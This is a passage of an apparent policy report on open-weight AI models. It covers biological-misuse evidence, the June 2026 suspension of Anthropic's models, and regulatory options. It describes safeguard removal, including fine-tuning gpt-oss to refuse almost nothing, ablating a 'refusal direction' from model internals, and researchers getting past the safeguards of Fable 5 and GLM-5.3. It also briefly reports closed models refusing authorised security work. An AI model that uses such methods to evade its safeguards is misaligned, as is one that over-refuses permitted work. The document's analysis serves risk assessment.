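A language model could help such a person find and understand scattered information, plan the work, and figure out why an experiment failed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports progress on all three. The best models beat biologists with PhDs on difficult open-ended questions, and their troubleshooting advice was up to 90% better than experts'. AISI also asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times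 as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet. If, for example, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.

Someone with workable instructions still needs a laboratory, equipment, biological materials and the skill to use them. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and is learned by doing. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to handle liquids accurately within weeks, but diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They think the simplest kinds of misuse require only the basic skills. The trials with novices described below give some evidence of what people can do with basic skills.

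### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable outsider could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. OpenAI rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. It also trained the model on biology problems and taught it to use a web browser better.

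According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the decision to publish depended on two questions:

1. Could an attacker fine-tune the model to reach the "High" level in biology? At that level, a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.
2. Would the release significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models?

An internal committee answered no to the first question. On the second, OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests. The table shows how the deliberately harmful version performed.

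| Comparison | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3, on OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| o3, on SecureBio's four tests | About equal on average |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 update), on SecureBio's tests | About 3–5 points better |
| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, on OpenAI's tests | Generally the best, often by little |
| Human experts | Better at long written answers, worse at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions |

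OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way, so its comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. That makes OpenAI's answer to the second question more convincing.

The first answer relies heavily on o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High". But o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory problems, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities (*AIs are expert level at many virology skills*). If OpenAI was wrong about o3, a slightly weaker model could also be dangerous. Most of the tests also used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, and none involved a novice in a laboratory.

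Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out all of the model's capabilities. Their training data were limited and did not include the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much of some biology data, and found little difference in biology scores. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of filtering.

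Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the second question has a different flaw, which is that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. Starting from o3's score on the virology test, six releases that each added three points would reach about 61%, the score that SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives for one of the strongest closed models of late 2026. The first question is meant to catch this, but it works only if developers keep asking it and have a reliable way to answer it.

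### What testers know about the models of 2026

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since gpt-oss. Even on Epoch AI's lowest plausible estimate, Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5 in general ability by April 2026, and Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro came later. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model as "High" in biology as a precaution. General ability is an imperfect guide to skill in biology, but the developers of these open-weight models could no longer reassure people by showing that their models were weaker than o3.

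Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a test of how much K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro could help someone make a biological weapon. Their joint test of K3 focused on hacking, and CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it covered scientific knowledge but not biological misuse. CAISI has the authority to test for biological misuse, since NIST, its parent body, lists biosecurity among the risks it should evaluate. The UK and US governments may have results that they consider too sensitive to publish.

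More is public about GLM-5.2, mostly about its safeguards. CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, and that people who run it themselves can get around its safeguards. SaferAI similarly found that it refused no dual-use biology tasks. These results don't show whether a novice could do anything dangerous with the answers.

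Some private testing fills part of the gap. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent audit, covered dual-use knowledge. SecureBio runs a public dashboard of biology scores for models from nine companies, all tested with the same settings so that the scores are useful for comparison. However, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used one of 2026's leading open-weight models.

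Developers of closed models face similar uncertainty but can respond to it after launch. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that publishes weights has fewer safeguards available.

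### Trials with novices

The largest laboratory trial so far found little benefit from AI. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one commonly used in research. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best closed models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

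| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the core tasks could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A modest benefit from these models is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

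Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This suggests they lacked skills that people learn by watching others, but the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from a DNA assembly task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could work, and 12 of those succeeded.

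The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had received good advice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But according to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger benefit.

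AI already helps novices much more with work done entirely on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The contrast with Hong and colleagues' result suggests that laboratory work still limits novices more than knowledge does.

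Both trials leave out some of what a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and complete the whole project, probably in secret, but could take longer than eight weeks. Trials with novices also don't show how much AI would help someone with a biology degree, who can recognise bad advice and already has the basic skills.

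### Whether biology favours the attacker

In Amodei's reply to the open letter, published by Anthropic, he gives biology as his example of a field that may favour attackers. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case", he writes, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

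That programme supports his point about distribution more than his point about invention. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A year later, only about half of the world's population had received a full initial course. AI may shorten the design stage further, but it will do less to speed up clinical trials, build factories or persuade people to be vaccinated. Masks, better ventilation and rapid tests can help sooner, especially if governments buy them in advance.

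The word "quickly" is the weaker part of his argument, because would-be attackers have historically struggled with biology. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed, and it later killed people with nerve gas. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a government scientist with years of experience. The low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' trial also suggest that the work is difficult. However, more than half of the novices without AI in that trial learned to grow cells, which supports Jia and colleagues' view that the basic skills are within reach.

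Automation may reduce the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and the researchers did not test whether it would help a novice do dangerous work. The operator of such a laboratory could also refuse a suspicious request, whichever model the customer had used to write it.

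Companies that make DNA to order can also help by comparing orders with known dangerous sequences and checking who is buying. This screening is especially valuable against open-weight models because it still works after someone has removed a model's safeguards. American companies have mostly screened orders voluntarily, and NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes the first serious bipartisan bill in Congress to require screening. SecureBio's tests of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards suggest that screening is not a complete barrier, so it needs improvement as well as wider use.

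Another objection is that an open-weight model adds little if closed models give the same help. In Zhang's trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This suggests the marginal risk of open weights was small for those tasks. That risk may have grown since, because some closed models now block more requests. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its full safeguards, refused every request in SecureBio's test on evading DNA screening.

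SecureBio also found that an early version of that model refused only 2.1% of the same requests when the separate biology classifiers were switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them even without the classifiers. The problem would have been much more serious in an open-weight release, where OpenAI could not have replaced the early version in this way.

### Why waiting for evidence is riskier than in cybersecurity

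| | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Constant, so changes can show up in the data | Very rare |
| Worst outcome | Serious damage, with deaths possible | A pandemic that kills millions |
| Remedy | A software fix, often within days | Vaccines and treatments, over months or years |
| Barriers besides knowledge | Few, since most of the work is on a computer | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |

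With so few attempts, a lack of attacks says little about whether AI has increased the risk. If the chance of a major attack in any year is *p*, then

*chance of no attack in n years = (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose the chance of a biological attack was 1% a year and open-weight models doubled it to 2%. The chance of five years without an attack would fall only from 95% to 90%, so five years without one would be weak evidence about whether the risk had doubled. But if such an attack killed five million people, the extra percentage point would mean an average of 50,000 more deaths a year. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

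A government can therefore wait for incidents before it tightens rules on models that are good at hacking, although people will be harmed in the meantime. If it does the same in biology, its first clear evidence may be a pandemic, so most of the useful evidence has to come from experiments. The trials so far show only a modest benefit in the laboratory, which doesn't justify restricting every model with some knowledge of virology.

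Open-weight models lag several months behind closed ones, which leaves some time for those experiments. Researchers can give novices a new closed model and find out roughly what the next open-weight models will make possible. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, short enough to finish within that lag. But they published the results six months after it ended, and by then an open-weight model may have caught up.

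## Open weights and the concentration of power

If a developer keeps a model's weights private, control stays with the developer and any government that can give it orders. Supporters of open weights consider this a danger in itself. As more work and public services come to depend on a few closed models, the companies running them gain a say over who may use AI, for what and at what price. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open, but accepts that open weights also let criminals use it with nobody to stop them. The risk of being cut off was mostly hypothetical until June 2026, when every user of Anthropic's two strongest models lost access.

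### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to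 the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives the order and disables both models |
| 13 June | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
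| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai gave only paying customers access to GLM-5.2, through its own service, which it could have withdrawn as easily as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. It released the weights on 16 June, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026). Many accounts nevertheless say that Z.ai released an open-weight rival the day after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the market's reply and say the timing was no coincidence. But Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the order could have affected only the timing and marketing of the release.

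The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that David Sacks, giving the government's version, said Anthropic had declined to fix the problem on the government's terms. Without the letter, outsiders can't tell how serious officials thought the danger was.

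### What the suspension showed about closed models

The suspension confirmed that a government can cut off a closed model within hours, without publishing its reasons. Switching to another American company would have only partly solved the problem, because OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers that same month at the US government's request. Competition between closed American labs protects customers from one company's decisions, but the government can still restrict their access to the other labs' models.

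In response, the European Union stressed digital sovereignty, and an Emirati official told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners" (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). Two months earlier, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had advised American companies to address such concerns by promising continuity in a crisis (CNAS (2026)). That promise is harder to believe when the companies' own government can cause the crisis by issuing an order.

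Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Alibaba's Qwen. Both projects chose Qwen in 2025, so they show that open weights were attractive before the order, not that the order drove anyone away. The outage was short, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order would not have affected anyone who had already downloaded them. That would have been good if the danger was as small as Anthropic believed, and bad if it was large. Because the model was closed, Anthropic could train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and apply it to every user at once, but the same control over access also makes it possible to cut users off.

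A better legal process could make that power less arbitrary. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law with transparent and fair procedures. Such a law would mostly protect Americans, though. A hospital in Brazil, for example, would still depend on how the United States chose to treat foreigners.

### Whether the suspension contained the capability

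Critics of the order also concluded from GLM-5.2 that restricting American models does not keep their abilities away from adversaries. Sivesind presents GLM-5.2 as a match for Mythos at finding flaws, based partly on a test by the security company Semgrep. The test used flaws that let a website's users open other people's records by changing an identifying number. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on F1, which combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 32–37%.

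That is a good result on one kind of flaw, but the comparison was not with Mythos. Z.ai claimed to match Mythos more broadly, but outsiders could not check this properly, partly because Mythos was often unavailable. AISI's tests in July placed GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is weaker than Mythos. So GLM-5.2 did not show in June that the strongest hacking abilities could no longer be controlled. GLM-5.3 came much closer in late August, when it wrote working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview.

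The order restricting who could use Claude could not stop a Chinese lab from training its own model, so at most it could keep Mythos-level skills from foreign attackers for the weeks or months until an open-weight model had them too. But it also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who could have used that delay. About 100 American organisations regained access after two weeks, and Anthropic's international partners had to wait longer.

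### Use, price and adaptation

Companies and governments that run an open-weight model themselves avoid this risk. *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), an Indian commentary from ChinaTechNews, argues that a Chinese open-weight model on Indian hardware may leave India more independent than an American model behind an API, because every query to the American model would go to a company under US jurisdiction.

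Open weights also put pressure on prices. The day after GLM-5.2's weights came out, Willison found nine companies offering it on OpenRouter, almost all for $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30. But GLM-5.2 uses a lot of tokens, so its cost in AISI's simulated attack, a little over half that of Claude Opus, is probably a fairer guide to the saving.

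Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. The figure overstates these models' share of the whole market, because OpenRouter mainly serves developers who like to switch between models, and many large customers buy directly from closed labs. But it does show that customers who can easily change models often choose a cheaper open one.

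People also modify open-weight models, whereas customers of a closed model can make only the changes its developer allows. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. Many derivatives are only compressed copies, but others involve substantial changes. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1 to answer questions it had avoided because of Chinese censorship.

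GLM-5.2's weights fill 1.5 terabytes, far too much for a home computer, although Sivesind writes that the model runs on "consumer-grade hardware". Most people will therefore rent access from a host, and a government can give orders to hosts too. But customers can move to a host in another country and keep the same model, which Fable 5's users could not do.

IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that openness also moves the cost of computing to users. Countries that adopt Chinese models have to pay for chips to run them independently, and most of those chips come from Nvidia. Gladstein notes in *Journal of Democracy* that Nvidia also acquired Hugging Face, so one company now sells most of the hardware and owns the main site for downloading models.

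### Research that needs the weights

Some research requires changing a model's internal calculations to see the effect. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues recorded these calculations in 13 open chat models while the models read harmful and harmless requests. For each model, they took the average difference between the two sets of recordings, which gave them a single pattern. When they removed the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones too. An outsider could not have done this through an ordinary API, which returns only text. The finding helped explain why refusal training is fragile, but it also gave people an inexpensive way to undo that training.

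Open weights also help auditors, because the developer can't close the account of someone who publishes embarrassing results. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". His concern shows how much academics already depend on a few Chinese companies, and it would be smaller if American labs published models of similar strength.

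### Dependence on the next release

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) makes the best argument against the view that open weights make a country independent. Like the House committees, Sharma points out that a country still needs the developer for the next version. She adds that it increasingly depends on the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that go with the model. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The episode shows the influence of both China and the United States.

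Sharma calls the dependence shallow for now, because a ministry can still switch to an American model within months. It could deepen if developers build more specialised software and adapted models around one Chinese model family. DeepSeek, for instance, has released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it came out.

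Beijing may also restrict the supply of open-weight models. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, up to a ban on public release. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later that month, treats the proposal as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights, which would affect countries that build on them.

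The exemption for APIs matters a great deal to those countries. If the draft became law, foreigners could freely use Chinese models through APIs, which a company or government can switch off, but Beijing would oversee the release of open weights, which nobody can switch off. The rules may be mild. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks later. But a country that turned to Chinese models because of the June order would still depend on a government's permission for the next model.

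### Authoritarian governments as users

Open weights are available to dissidents and also to the governments they fear. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models to analyse intelligence. This broke Llama's terms of use, but *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (The Diplomat, 2024) observes that Meta could never enforce them on the Chinese army.

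Llama gave China's government little that Chinese labs could not provide a few months later. The gain may be greater for a smaller authoritarian state that has no AI industry and that closed labs would refuse to serve. It could use an open-weight model to read millions of intercepted messages, a job that once took a large staff. It also has more computing power than its critics and already holds their data. An activist who downloads the same model gets a capable assistant and privacy, but this does not necessarily shift the balance in the activist's favour.

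### Who can train the next model

Renting chips for one large training run is cheaper than the industry's spending suggests. DeepSeek V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.788 million hours of chip time. At the same efficiency, a run of 10²⁵ operations, which Kimi K3 very probably exceeded, would take

*2.788 million × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 8.4 million hours*

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $17 million, less than half the budget of the European OpenEuroLLM project. The project can't use the rest of its budget to buy what makes such a run succeed, such as lessons from years of failed experiments, good training data and people who have done it before. Published weights contain none of these, although technical reports like DeepSeek's include some of the know-how.

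Costs rise steeply for anyone who wants to lead instead of follow. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest cloud companies to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese founders say a shortage of computing power leaves even China about two years behind the United States. The lag in published models is much shorter, partly because of copying.

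Open weights spread the power to use, adapt and study a model, and they weaken a closed lab's control over prices. They do much less to spread the power to train the next model or decide whether to publish it, which stays with a few companies and the governments with authority over them. A country that has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep it, but if the releases stopped, its model would fall further behind the frontier every month. To keep up without training its own models, the country needs suppliers in more than one country, so that no single government can cut off all of them.

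## Measures that could limit a dangerous release

Having suppliers in several countries protects users from any single government, but also means that no single government can prevent a dangerous release. A government has the most control before a model is published, when it can require tests, order a delay or make the developer liable for harm. After publication, it can only make the model harder to use.

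### Testing before release

A testing rule must specify which models need testing, who tests them and what happens if a model fails. Lawmakers can select models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is easy to count, or by what the models can do, which matters more. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that a capability threshold is easier to justify in law than any rule based on openness, because regulators generally look at foreseeable risk and the likelihood of harm.

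A test of an open-weight model has to cover the versions an attacker could make from it, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did. A rushed test could also pass a dangerous model. Japan's AI Safety Institute at first found almost no skill at writing exploits in GLM-5.3 because of the settings the institute used. If an open-weight model fails the test, adding classifiers won't help. The developer has to either remove the dangerous skill, which may mean retraining the model, or keep the weights private.

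OpenAI's blueprint for testing relies on private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a private assessment industry would have to be built from scratch, and that a government body might work faster and more independently while there are only about five frontier labs. Including the open-weight developers close behind them would at least double that number. Under the blueprint, the testing rule would be effective only if CAISI, the US testing body, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

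American developers might challenge a licence requirement in court. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads weights for that purpose, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they count as speech. Even so, Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. Such protections in other fields have included quick licensing decisions and prompt access to a court.

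### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI, which deal mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

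| Bill | Who assesses models or developers | Power over a release | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a government licence | Developers report risks, and emergency orders can suspend a model | Covers publication, but the July version probably misses today's leading models |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The government must approve a model first | Could stop an American developer from publishing |
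| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the company | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Could stop an American developer, but mostly after 18 months |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July version, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), clearly covers open weights. It lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new risk assessment and a public report. A developer who offered a model through an API and published the weights two weeks later, as Moonshot and Z.ai have done, would have to report twice.

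However, the July version applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K3 would reach that threshold only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as DeepSeek V3 used, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token. Amazon's Ergo has fewer active parameters and would need about 300 trillion. These estimates are uncertain because the threshold also counts reinforcement learning, but both models probably fall below it. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, so as training became more efficient, the rules would fail to cover increasingly capable models.

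The July version also requires independent verification only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifiers would report at least every six months on how well the developer manages risk. The developer would not need their approval for each release, so it could publish a model's weights between reports.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days on a full finding, with fines of up to $10 million a day. An order could stop a planned release, but once the weights were out, it would only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

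Under one definition in the July version, information that a model provides does not count towards catastrophic risk if the public can already find it elsewhere, but the other source can't be another AI model of the same general kind. A developer therefore couldn't use an earlier open-weight model that provides the same hazardous information to argue that a release poses no marginal risk.

Hashim and colleagues mention no separate rule for open weights in the MONITOR or SAFE bills. Even without one, MONITOR's approval requirement would suit open weights well, because it applies while the government can still prevent publication. SAFE would go further by having models tested before a company uses them even internally. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, which is longer than the time between Kimi K2's release and December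 2026. Neither bill could place evaluators at Moonshot, Kimi K2's developer, because its offices are in Beijing.

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). Developers can't do that to copies on other people's machines, so unless lawmakers made an exception, the bill would effectively ban publishing the weights of any model it covered.

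Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. If Hashim is right, the draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June proposal to let the government block models that fail safety tests.

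### Z.ai's two-week delay

A developer can also choose to delay releasing a model's weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. Axios reported that selected security partners could work with the model in controlled environments in the meantime. Paying subscribers could still use it through Z.ai's own service during the delay, from $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for access to their strongest hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

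The delay gave Z.ai time to test and strengthen its safeguards, but there is little public evidence that it made the release safer. Anthropic's researchers later got past the safeguards most of the time. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai also announced that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, so they had found these before the delay began. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the full model.

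For hacking, a delay protects people only if it lasts long enough for them to install the fixes:

*useful delay = time to find the flaws + time to fix them + time to install the fixes*

Suppose defenders need two weeks to scan a browser with the new model, three weeks to repair the flaws they find and one week to update most users. They would need six weeks in total, three times what Z.ai allowed. If the same flaws are in a hospital device that gets updates twice a year, the update alone could take six months.

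Whoever has early access must also be able to repair the software that matters. A security company can find a flaw in an industrial controller, but usually only the manufacturer can fix it. The developer should also announce in advance which test results would extend the delay. Otherwise it will be under pressure to publish on the promised date regardless of the results.

### Bans, procurement rules and disclosure

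Once a model is public, a government can ban its use, refuse to buy it or make companies disclose that they use it. These rules work on organisations that obey the law and have something to lose. A bank would probably remove a banned model within weeks, but someone planning to break into the bank already risks prison, and a ban would add little to that risk.

Mishcon de Reya makes a similar point about the safeguards on closed models, which it says "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else". That is an overstatement, because some criminals lack the skill or patience to get around a safeguard. But the description is nearly true of a ban on using a downloaded model, because copies would still circulate.

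A ban would also harm defenders. Mishcon de Reya reports that closed models regularly refuse to help with authorised security work, such as reproducing an exploit on a system the tester has permission to attack. The firm says running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do that work.

Procurement rules make more sense as protection against hidden flaws or data leaks, which harm the organisation using the model. The ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies addresses that kind of risk, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using DeepSeek against those agencies.

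### Exports, chips and hosting

As Lawfare noted, the United States had applied export controls only to the chips used for AI until it extended them to Anthropic's two strongest models. This worked because Anthropic still held the weights. A developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can then work "only at the right chokepoints". The most plausible chokepoints are chips and the companies that host models.

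Export rules may encourage publication. The Biden administration's short-lived rule on model weights exempted published ones, so a developer would have needed a licence to send a dangerous model abroad privately but not to release it to everyone. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries facing the rule could use open release to escape it. An analysis in Just Security argues that export controls on open models are too porous to work, and recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks.

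Chips are easier to control than model weights because they are scarce and physical. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers them the only realistic place to enforce limits. Having fewer chips would slow Chinese labs' training, but it would not affect models that are already public or stop an American company from publishing its own. Chip controls might also make Chinese labs more willing to publish their models, because labs with fewer chips would depend more on other companies to run them.

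*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. That is a serious objection to controls meant to secure leadership, but if the aim is to give defenders time, a delay is useful even if China eventually catches up.

Rules for hosting companies could hinder some attackers, because few individuals can run the largest models themselves. Governments could require companies that host models above some level of capability to screen requests, keep records and close suspicious accounts. But an attacker can get around such rules by renting a bare server and installing the model without telling the owner, using a host in another country, or taking over someone else's machines. Requiring owners of large servers to check their customers' identities would make some of these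 workarounds harder. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Hosting rules would not affect models small enough to run at home.

### Liability

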